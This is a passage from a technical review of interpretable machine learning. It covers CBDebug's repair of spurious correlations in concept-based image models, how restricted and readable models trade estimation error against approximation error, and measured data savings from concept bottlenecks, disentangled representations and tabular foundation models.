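| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights greatly weaken the link between the background and the type of bird, but they don't remove it. Before weighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. With the weights, the shares are about 61% and 12%, whereas ideal weights would make both 26%.

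**Augment.** The software is most likely to add a piece of a deleted concept to images with low weights, which are mostly those with the usual background. For example, it may paste patches of bamboo into a photograph of a duck on a lake. The class stays the same because the user has said that bamboo is irrelevant.

**Retrain.** The model then trains on the altered images with the new weights.

### How well CBDebug works

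Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on two kinds of model. PIP-Net finds its own image patches and typically uses 100 to 200 of them. The post-hoc concept bottleneck uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to score each image against written concepts such as "hooked beak" or "harbor". Although it is called post-hoc, it bases its predictions on these concepts, typically 10 to 30 of them. They could retrain all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of the post-hoc bottleneck.

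Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts. They worked on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
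| Delete the concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Delete and retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the post-hoc bottleneck, probably because it had so few concepts that little remained without the spurious ones. Normal retraining then let the old correlations return through related concepts, just as the inhaler replaced asthma. On Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among the bottleneck's top concepts after users had deleted others such as "lake" and "forest". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat.

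The largest gain with CBDebug was 26 percentage points, for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds. That model started with very low accuracy on the worst group, and after the repair it still got only about half of that group right. Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better. PIP-Net's gains on Waterbirds were smaller but more consistent, and the full method clearly beat either of its parts.

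ProtoPDebug made no difference in this comparison, possibly because it leaves the correlation in the data. The test also wasn't ideal for it, because Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug for a different prototype network and for repeated rounds of feedback, whereas the students marked each model's concepts once.

Agreement among the students about PIP-Net's patches was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift, but for the written concepts it was only 51% and 45%. CBDebug still improved the average result, so it seems to work even with imperfect feedback. However, the students had an easier job than most engineers, because the researchers told them that the models relied on spurious features and explained what to look for. The researchers had also added likely spurious features to the list of written concepts, which helped because users can't mark a feature, such as a blurred background,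 if the bottleneck has no concept for it.

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, which judged each concept from its name. This let them add two datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and gender was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The repaired model's top concepts for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house", so its description of hair made little sense. On ISIC, a set of skin lesion images with distractions such as rulers and ink marks, the AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is only slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

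### Repairing opaque networks

CBDebug uses its readable concepts mainly to estimate which images have an unusual background. Other methods get similar information without anyone reading the model. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the images that model gets wrong. When Enouen and Galhotra applied it to PIP-Net, worst-group accuracy reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. The gains were about half of CBDebug's on Waterbirds and nearly three-quarters of CBDebug's on MetaShift, with no human feedback. Just Train Twice, a similar method, brought no improvement.

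Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of repairing an ordinary image network when data are scarce. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions, for nine datasets in total. The eight artificially biased datasets each had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. The spurious features included background brightness, watermark opacity, gender, and the colour cast of tissue slides from different hospitals.

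The methods work as follows:

- Deep feature reweighting refits only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it from every image's representation.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
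- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark is bolder and the person still isn't smiling, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on a dataset's four groups. The figures are averages over datasets, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results. For the last column, they estimated the group labels with SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps to find images the network classifies for similar reasons. SpRAy gave usable labels on only five datasets.

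| Method | What people must supply | All nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Five datasets, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all images | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature on a representative sample | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
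| RR-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature on a representative sample | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | A teacher who can judge altered images | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. It is the only one of the five methods that doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious feature beforehand, since the teacher only has to recognise the true class. The other four also used group labels to choose their settings. Most minority groups had only two validation images, so that choice was partly luck.

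An engineer can therefore repair an opaque network, but someone still has to supply information about the fault. Delzer and Bender tried to estimate this information from the network, but automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they picked out the clusters by eye, knowing what they were looking for. For one minority group, only 20% of the resulting labels were right. In the hair-colour data, the clusters separated images by background colour instead of gender. Supplying the information is much easier with a bottleneck that has a concept for the spurious feature, because a person can mark that concept by name. Neither study gave the same feedback to a bottleneck and an ordinary network, so it is unclear which would be more accurate after the repair.

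The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Bender helped develop the method, and the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse images that the network had already fitted almost perfectly, although its developers recommend fresh ones. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue slides, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because they lacked the medical expertise to tell whether the altered slides were realistic.

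## Why might a readable model need less data?

Any saving in data comes from what the readable form rules out before training starts, so it doesn't depend on someone reading the model, as finding and repairing faults does. For example, an additive model of ten features, each cut into ten bins, has about 100 heights to estimate, one for each bin. With 1,000 patients spread evenly over the bins, each height would be estimated from 100 patients. A table with a separate risk for every combination of bins would have ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty.

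A restriction can also exclude the true relationship. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of age in a model that predicts reoffending. The risk falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age, so no amount of data would let it learn that shape. An additive model can learn it easily because it can fit a curve for age.

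In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe this trade-off in the standard way. A learning method picks a model from a permitted class. The estimation error is how much worse the chosen model is than the best model in the class. It comes from chance patterns in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which more data can't reduce. Restricting the class further usually lowers the estimation error but may raise the approximation error. Statisticians describe much the same trade-off as one between variance and bias. Theorems can bound the estimation error, but deciding whether a class suits the task requires knowledge of the subject.

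### An example with 200 inputs

Suppose y is a weighted sum of 200 inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The weighted sum, or signal, also has variance 1, and so does the noise. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 1 because of the noise, so we compare models by their excess error, which is the amount above 1. A model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average has an excess error of 1.

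Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Suppose someone decides in advance to use only p of the inputs, and the omitted inputs carry a share e of the signal's variance. With n training examples, where n is at least p + 2, the expected mean squared error on new cases is

(1 + e) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove this formula and credit it to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman. The first factor is everything the chosen inputs cannot predict, namely the noise and the omitted signal. The second is the price of estimating p weights from n examples. Subtracting 1 gives the excess error:

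- With all 200 inputs, it is 200/(n − 201).
- With ten chosen inputs, it is e + (1 + e) × 10/(n − 11).

With 250 examples, the model that uses all 200 inputs has an excess error of 4.08, about four times that of a model that ignores the inputs. Each estimated weight is typically off by about 0.14, while the true weights would be only about 0.07 if the signal were spread evenly over the inputs. Each prediction combines the errors from all 200 weights. A model that uses only ten inputs has an excess error of 0.04 if those inputs carry the whole signal, and still only 0.56 if they miss half of it.

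| Training examples | All 200 inputs, least squares | All 200 inputs, ridge regression | Ten inputs with the whole signal | Ten inputs with half the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.08 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 581 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

When the ten inputs carry the whole signal, the restriction saves a great deal of data. The full least-squares model needs 4,981 examples to match what the restricted model achieves with 250. When they miss part of the signal, the two models are equally good at

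n = 201 + 190/e

which is 581 examples for e = 0.5. Beyond that point the restriction does harm, because the missing signal still costs at least 0.5 while the full model keeps improving. If the ten inputs miss only 5% of the signal, the restriction helps until there are 4,001 examples. Noise extends its useful range too. If the noise has variance 4 instead of 1, the 190 in the formula becomes 760, and the crossing for e = 0.5 moves from 581 to 1,721.

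These figures assume that someone chose the ten inputs without looking at the 250 examples. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten inputs from 200. Searching through them using the same small sample would select some inputs that appear to matter only by chance, so the error would be higher than the formula gives. Part of the advantage in the table therefore comes from already knowing which inputs to use.

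*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) proves that no method has a lower worst-case error than least squares if the true weights could be anything. Any method that improves on least squares therefore has to assume something about the weights, and the ten-input model assumes that 190 of them are zero. The paper also finds that normally distributed inputs are almost the easiest case, so the full model would seldom do much better on real inputs.

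Ridge regression makes a weaker assumption, that the weights are small. It keeps all 200 inputs and uses only the squared part of the elastic net's penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero. The table's ridge column uses the standard large-sample formula with the best possible penalty. At 250 examples, ridge regression has almost the same error as the model whose ten inputs miss half the signal, and the crossing point falls from 581 examples to about 240. The model whose ten inputs carry the whole signal is still far better, with an error of 0.04 against 0.55 for ridge regression. Comparing a readable model with an unpenalised one can greatly exaggerate how much it reduces the need for data, and engineers rarely train large models without some kind of penalty.

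### Noise and the Rashomon set

Rudin and her colleagues make a separate argument for simple models based on the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) measure the set's size as a fraction of all the models in the class, which they call the Rashomon ratio.

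In an artificial case, the simple models are scattered at random among 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough to give a 99% probability that the best simple model performs nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156.

In practice, simple models aren't scattered at random, so another version of the proof uses more realistic conditions. This version requires every good complex model to have a simple model close to it, meaning one that makes similar predictions. A small change in a model's predictions must also cause only a small change in its error. Finally, the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models. The more separate neighbourhoods it contains, the more simple models it is certain to include.

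The argument depends heavily on the closeness condition. If even one good complex model has a simple neighbour, that neighbour is nearly as accurate, however few other good models there are. Closeness is plausible for some model classes. For example, shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones that don't depend on fine detail. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest checking whether many different learning methods perform about equally well on the same data, which would be an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set.

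Loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO show that sign. The 2024 paper by Rudin and nine colleagues that shares its title with her INFORMS keynote compares seven methods for predicting who will default. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a readable additive risk model, and varied by about two points between test sets. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The models also differed in how much they relied on particular variables. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the additive risk model by only 1%.

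Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why such datasets are common. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome, such as whether a borrower happens to lose a job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and someone flips 20% of the labels at random, its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
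2. With more variance, training error becomes a worse guide to error on new cases, so complex models overfit more.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class. In a simulation on four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good, so an even simpler good model may exist.

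The researchers prove the first step for several kinds of noise and support the second with an error bound. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions about the features and leaves, and also observe it in trees and linear models on 19 datasets. They acknowledge that the evidence for the overall link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much simpler the best model should become as label noise increases. Suppose training minimises the share of wrong answers, L, plus a penalty λ times the model's complexity. Flipping a share ρ of the labels at random changes L to (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. The difference in accuracy between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, while the penalty stays the same. This has the same effect as training on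 the original labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ), so flipping 25% of the labels doubles the effective penalty.

Suppose each extra leaf in a decision tree adds a penalty equal to one percentage point of error. A leaf that reduces error by 1.5 points is worth keeping when the labels are clean. After a quarter of the labels are flipped, the same leaf reduces error by only 0.75 points, so the best tree no longer includes it. Boner and colleagues report that trees with between four and ten leaves matched the accuracy of opaque models on eight recidivism and credit datasets.

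### Equal accuracy is a different claim

The FICO comparison used the same amount of training data for every method. It is good evidence that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, but it doesn't show that the readable model would need fewer examples to reach that accuracy. Showing that would require comparing the methods at several sample sizes.

The 2019 theory contains only a weak link to sample size. For a class of M models and n training examples, the guaranteed limit on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to √((log M + c)/n), where c depends on the required confidence. Searching 526 models instead of 100,000 gives the same guarantee with only about 30% fewer examples. The guarantee also covers the worst case, so it is a poor estimate of how many examples a method needs in practice.

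Noise makes learning harder for every model and often hurts complex ones more, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data a simple model needs. In the AIhub interview, Rudin says that noise makes simple and complex models statistically harder to tell apart. If two models are hard to tell apart, choosing the readable one loses little accuracy, but it may not reduce the number of training examples needed.

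Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, which she contrasts with tasks such as recognising a chair, where the image determines the answer. Complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, but she says they have made little difference on many noisy problems. Her argument therefore gives no reason to expect a concept bottleneck or a readable language model to match an opaque network. Her "simple" models for tabular data are more flexible than linear models. They include decision trees optimised as a whole instead of one split at a time, and additive models with curves.

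### Concepts and expert knowledge as restrictions

In a concept bottleneck, the final prediction can use only the named concepts, much as the restricted least-squares model can use only ten inputs. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) analyses bottlenecks built on CLIP, the network that matches images with text. CLIP turns each image into a long list of numbers. In this analysis, each concept's value is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of the concept values.

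They conclude that a bottleneck should use as few concepts as possible while losing little of the signal, and that lost signal matters more as the number of examples grows. Both conclusions agree with the least-squares example. Their exact formula for the gain is less reliable, because it gives a positive error even when the labels have no noise, the concepts carry the whole signal and there are more examples than concepts. In that case, least squares would find the right weights exactly.

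A second result concerns spurious features, such as the indoor and outdoor scenes in MetaShift's cat and dog photographs. The bias in a concept's weight grows with the overlap between CLIP's representations of that concept and of "outdoors", and disappears only when there is no overlap. "Leash" might overlap with "outdoors" a good deal and "floppy ears" much less, though a concept's name is only a rough guide to how CLIP represents it.

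The saving applies only to the step from concepts to answer. Another part of the model, usually a large network, still has to detect the concepts. CLIP has already learned from a huge collection of captioned images, so a bottleneck built on it benefits from that data. A bottleneck trained from scratch has to learn its concepts from labels, as Koh and colleagues' model did with 112 bird attributes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar warn that errors in detecting one concept shrink its weight and distort the weights of the others.

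Experts can also restrict a model without a bottleneck, by specifying how its output should respond to its inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies rules about a model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. An expert might require the gradient to be zero for a hospital tag, or larger for one symptom than for another. Training can enforce such rules on unlabelled cases, which are often easy to collect.

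Their general bound has the same two sides as the trade between estimation and approximation error. With high probability, the error of the trained model is at most the sum of three terms:

- The first is the error of the best model that obeys the rule a little more strictly than training requires.
- The second is twice the Rademacher complexity of the permitted models, which measures how well they could fit random labels.
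- The third depends on the number of labelled examples and the required confidence, and the rule barely affects it.

A strict rule reduces estimation error but can increase approximation error, since it may exclude every good model. A rule that is only approximately true can still help, as long as it reduces estimation error more than it increases approximation error.

For linear models with many inputs, suppose an expert knows the direction of the true weights to within an angle τ. The rule then multiplies the bound on the second term by roughly sin τ, so an angle of 30 degrees halves it. Because this term falls with the square root of the number of examples, halving it has the same effect as using four times as many labelled examples. Reducing the third term still requires those extra examples, so the total saving is smaller.

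Neural networks need more precise rules. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, the researchers' bound improves on the standard one only if the expert specifies the gradient to within two-thirds of the average weight allowed per unit. If the total weight allowed stays fixed as the number of units grows, the rule must be more exact to improve the bound.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their method with rules taken from rough word lists, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive restaurant review. It was more accurate than the alternatives in most of the settings they tried. They expect gains mainly when labelled data are scarce, since ordinary training does well with enough labels.

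### Does readability itself save data?

This mathematics applies whether or not anyone can read the model. Suppose the signal in the 200-input example depends on ten uncorrelated mixtures, each a weighted sum of all 200 inputs with no name and no obvious meaning. A model restricted to those mixtures has an excess error of 0.04 at 250 examples, the same as a model restricted to the right ten named inputs. A model restricted to ten named inputs chosen at random would be just as readable, but on average it would miss 95% of the signal and have an excess error of 1.03, slightly worse than using no inputs. Pukdee and colleagues' rules also helped neural networks that remained opaque.

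A restriction saves data if it is close to true for the task. Readable restrictions may be true more often than arbitrary ones, because people can use what they know to choose them. Steve Ierome supplied this kind of knowledge when he suggested that past incidents would predict serious manhole events. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar explicitly make a similar assumption, that concepts that help people with a task should also help a model, since people designed the task. They say this has to be tested experimentally. The assumption is more plausible for recognising animals than for tasks where human experts do poorly.

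Opaque models also have restrictions, even when they have enough weights to fit any training set. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The least-squares method that Belkin and colleagues study picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example above, its excess error with all 200 inputs is 1.51 at 100 examples and 4.08 at 250. The error peaks when the numbers of inputs and examples are nearly equal and falls on both sides, a pattern known as double descent. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much data a model needs.

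Such a model can lose to a simpler one if someone chooses the simpler model's inputs well. Belkin and colleagues plot a case with 100 inputs, 40 examples and little noise, in which a few inputs carry most of the signal. By their formulas, the mean squared error is 0.67 with all 100 inputs, 1.26 with ten chosen at random and 0.12 with the ten most useful. A readable model easily beats the full model here if its builders know which inputs are most useful, but does much worse than the full model if they guess.

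Many researchers think large neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly often still work on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these networks generalise well but question the explanation. Classical theorems show that a simple class of models keeps the estimation error small. In the newer accounts, an individual network counts as simple because its weights are small or it has a short description, and no theorem yet connects that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. Researchers therefore can't predict from theory how much less data a readable model will need than a large network, and have to measure the difference in experiments.

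## How much data have transparent models saved in experiments?

The clearest data saving on images comes from Koh and colleagues' test of concept bottleneck models on knee x-rays. They trained each type of model on random subsets of the data. A sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the x-rays was as accurate as a standard network trained on all of them. On the bird photographs, the standard network beat the sequential and independent bottlenecks at every training size. The joint bottleneck, which can adjust its concepts during training to improve its final answers, did slightly better than the standard network when there were few photographs.

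### Fewer x-rays, more labels

The knee training set has 21,340 x-rays, each with a severity grade. A quarter of it is 5,335 x-rays, but the bottleneck learns from ten concept labels for each x-ray as well as the grade:

5,335 × (10 + 1) = 58,685 labels

The standard network learned from 21,340 labels, so the bottleneck needed 2.75 times as many labels but a quarter of the x-rays. If an x-ray with its grade costs a and each concept label costs b, the bottleneck's data is cheaper when a + 10b is less than 4a, or b is less than 0.3a. Koh and colleagues expect this to be common in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at an image can add labels at little cost.

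Radiologists didn't have to produce all 58,685 labels. The study that collected the x-rays assessed most of the concepts only in people who had clear signs of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues set eight of the ten concepts to zero.

The training set covers 2,456 people, with nearly nine x-rays each on average, because it includes both knees at up to five visits. If the researchers drew x-rays at random, their 25% sample of the x-rays still included most of the patients. Many of the x-rays they left out were repeat pictures of the same knees, which probably teach a model less than pictures of new patients would.

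The experiment also suited the bottleneck because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so the concepts contain nearly everything the second half of the model needs. Koh and colleagues also tuned every model's settings on the full dataset and reused them on the smaller subsets. This helped the standard network too, but someone with only 5,335 x-rays could not have done it.

The bird labels contain less information, because every bird of a species has the same 112 attributes. The original labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced them with the majority vote within each species. The resulting concept labels form a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 yes-or-no values, and add no information about an individual photograph beyond what its species name implies. Yet crowd workers made almost 3.7 million judgements to produce that table, covering 312 attributes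 in each of 11,788 photographs.

On the full knee dataset, the multitask network, which used the extra labels without forcing the answer through them, achieved about 70% of the sequential bottleneck's improvement. Koh and colleagues reported no results for this network on smaller subsets, so we can't tell how much of the data saving in the 25% result came from the labels and how much from the bottleneck.

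*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) offers indirect evidence. Its hybrid networks predict the concepts but can also send information around them, so a person can no longer see everything the answer depends on. They generally did better than both the plain bottleneck and an ordinary network, so concept labels can evidently help even without a strict bottleneck. On artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the class, the hybrids did no worse than the ordinary network.

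### Concepts that need no concept labels

CLIP can score an image against any written phrase, so a bottleneck built on it doesn't need people to label concepts in each image. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested such bottlenecks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using between 40 and 10,000 training images. GPT-4 proposed 20 concepts per class, and a selection procedure kept 20, 30 or 50 in total. Smaller concept sets did best with fewer than about 100 training images, and larger sets with more than about 200.

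The experiments also included three harder datasets, covering 200 bird species, 101 kinds of food and 47 textures. The bottleneck beat a linear classifier that used CLIP's raw output when there were fewer than ten images per class, but did worse when there were more. The theory of estimation and approximation error predicts this pattern. The bottleneck was therefore useful up to about 2,000 photographs for the birds and 470 for the textures, or ten per class.

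The CIFAR-10 results probably exaggerate the saving. The selection procedure fitted a model to one half of the training set, tested it on the other half, and kept concepts that reduced the error. A bottleneck trained on 40 images therefore used concepts chosen with labels from the whole training set.

The baseline was also weak. The researchers fitted it to CLIP's raw output, which has 512 numbers, by least squares without a penalty, so its error has a double-descent peak at about 512 examples. The tested sizes included 320 and 640, which are not far from that peak. Ridge regression would have been a stronger baseline. The bottleneck with 50 concepts has its own peak near 50 examples, which may partly explain why smaller concept sets did better there.

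In a separate test, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared their concepts with those selected by an earlier method, the label-free concept bottleneck. Both versions used the same CLIP model and a linear classifier. Accuracy differed by 7.3 to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the number of training images. People can read the concepts in both versions, so the difference comes from the choice of concepts rather than from readability.

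Their MetaShift experiment kept the training set at 1,700 photographs of cats and dogs and varied how many broke the usual pattern of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, from none to 221 (13%). The bottleneck's lead over the raw CLIP output was larger when there were fewer exceptions, so the bottleneck needed fewer examples of the rare combinations. The experiment didn't test smaller training sets overall. The researchers had checked by hand that none of the concepts described the surroundings, so the model also benefited from their knowledge that the surroundings were irrelevant.

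### Disentangled representations

A representation is the list of numbers that a network uses to describe an image. It is disentangled if each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position, affects only one or a few of the numbers. In an entangled representation, changing the colour might alter every number a little. A person can read a disentangled representation after working out which numbers stand for which factors, even though the network that produces it is opaque.

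Researchers had long argued that if a network learned disentangled representations from unlabelled images, later tasks would need fewer labelled examples, because a classifier could find each factor of variation in one place. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this with more than 10,000 trained models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained a simple classifier to recover the true factors from each representation, then divided its accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000 as a measure of data efficiency. More disentangled representations didn't reliably have higher ratios.

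The ratio of accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000 can be misleading. If one representation gives 60% accuracy with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000, and another gives 40% and 50%, the second has the higher ratio (0.80 against 0.67) even though the first is more accurate at both sizes. Locatello and colleagues also urge caution because their training methods often failed to produce disentangled representations, and the results depended heavily on the random starting point.

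van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task, similar to the picture puzzles in some intelligence tests. The puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing. In each row, between one and three factors stay constant, so all three objects might have the same colour. The solver has to work out which factors these are and choose the missing picture from six options.

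The researchers trained 360 encoders, the networks that produce the representations, on unlabelled pictures. They then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each encoder's output, 3,600 in all. Early in training, networks with more disentangled representations were more accurate, and how well a representation could reproduce the original picture mattered much less. By the end of training, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reproduction quality mattered more.

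The "few-sample" stage in this experiment was long. Each training step used 32 new puzzles, and the correlation was strong for up to 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles. It had largely disappeared by 100,000 steps, or 3.2 million puzzles. The size of the benefit also depended on which score measured disentanglement. Two of the five scores correlated strongly with puzzle accuracy, and two others only weakly.

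Locatello and Olivier Bachem worked on both studies, and the two findings are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. A classifier can easily recover one factor from one picture, even if the information is spread over several numbers. Comparing many factors across 14 pictures is harder, so a representation that keeps the factors separate may help more.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) later repeated the puzzle experiment with encoders that had learned from pairs of related images, and again found a benefit only at low sample sizes. Locatello's 2021 thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, includes both the negative result for simple classification and the positive one for puzzles.

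*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) used the same ratio. On a set of rendered shapes, its method with 100 labels kept 89.0% of the accuracy it achieved with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for DyGA, another disentanglement method. Comparing disentanglement methods with one another can't show whether they need fewer labels than an ordinary pretrained network.

The scores that measure disentanglement also require labels giving the true factors for many images. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to tell a good encoder from a bad one without those labels. An engineer may therefore have to label as many images to choose an encoder as disentanglement was supposed to save.

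### Giving names to learned factors

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, tried to turn such a representation into named concepts using few labels. Their encoder first learns separate factors from unlabelled data. People then label a small set of examples with the concepts, and a regression matches each concept to a learned factor and estimates how to convert one into the other. The regression uses a group lasso penalty, which tends to set all of a factor's weights to zero together, ideally leaving nonzero weights only for the matching factor.

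They prove that the weights are accurate to within E, with a failure probability of at most δ, if the number of labelled examples n is at least

64c²σ² × (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here d is the number of concepts, σ² is the variance of the noise in their values, and p is the number of weights per factor. The constant c is slightly above 1 if the learned factors are almost uncorrelated. For ten concepts with one weight each, a 5% failure probability and E equal to σ, the formula gives about 3,200 labelled examples. For a hundred concepts, it gives about 4,500. The number of examples grows slowly with the number of concepts, but each example needs a hundred labels instead of ten.

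In practice, the method needed far fewer. Fokkema and colleagues tested it on computer-generated images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table gives results for one of their encoders, averaged over 50 runs. R² measures how well the converted factors predict the concepts, where 1 is the best score.

| Labelled examples | Wrong matches, linear method | Wrong matches, neural network | R², linear method | R², neural network |
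|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 11% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The linear method achieved nearly perfect matching with 100 labelled examples, but an ordinary neural network did at least as well with the same labels. With another encoder, the linear method was slightly better at 20 examples. The linear method's main practical advantages are its guarantee and its speed, since the neural network took about 100 times as much computing time. Fokkema and colleagues measured how well the methods recovered concepts, but not whether the concepts reduced the number of labels needed for a further prediction, such as a diagnosis.

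### Small tables and pretrained models

On tabular data, readable models have usually been compared with boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, but now they also have to compete with pretrained tabular models. The best-known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, which is pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled rows and new cases, and it predicts the labels of the new cases in one pass without changing its weights. The latest version has 220 million weights, so nobody can read it as they would an additive model.

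These models have improved quickly. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, tuned versions of LightGBM and CatBoost ranked above the second version of TabPFN overall. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that the best version of its new model beat the strongest method without pretraining in 96% of comparisons on the same benchmark. In *TabAbax* (2026), published two months later, a newer pretrained model ranks first among 99 methods.

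Tabular foundation models may have a larger advantage on small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 datasets about loan defaults. TabPFN-3 scored higher on 13, by an average of 0.015 in AUROC, and its relative advantage tended to be smaller on larger tables. The trend was loose, however, and the largest relative gain was on a table with 100,000 rows.

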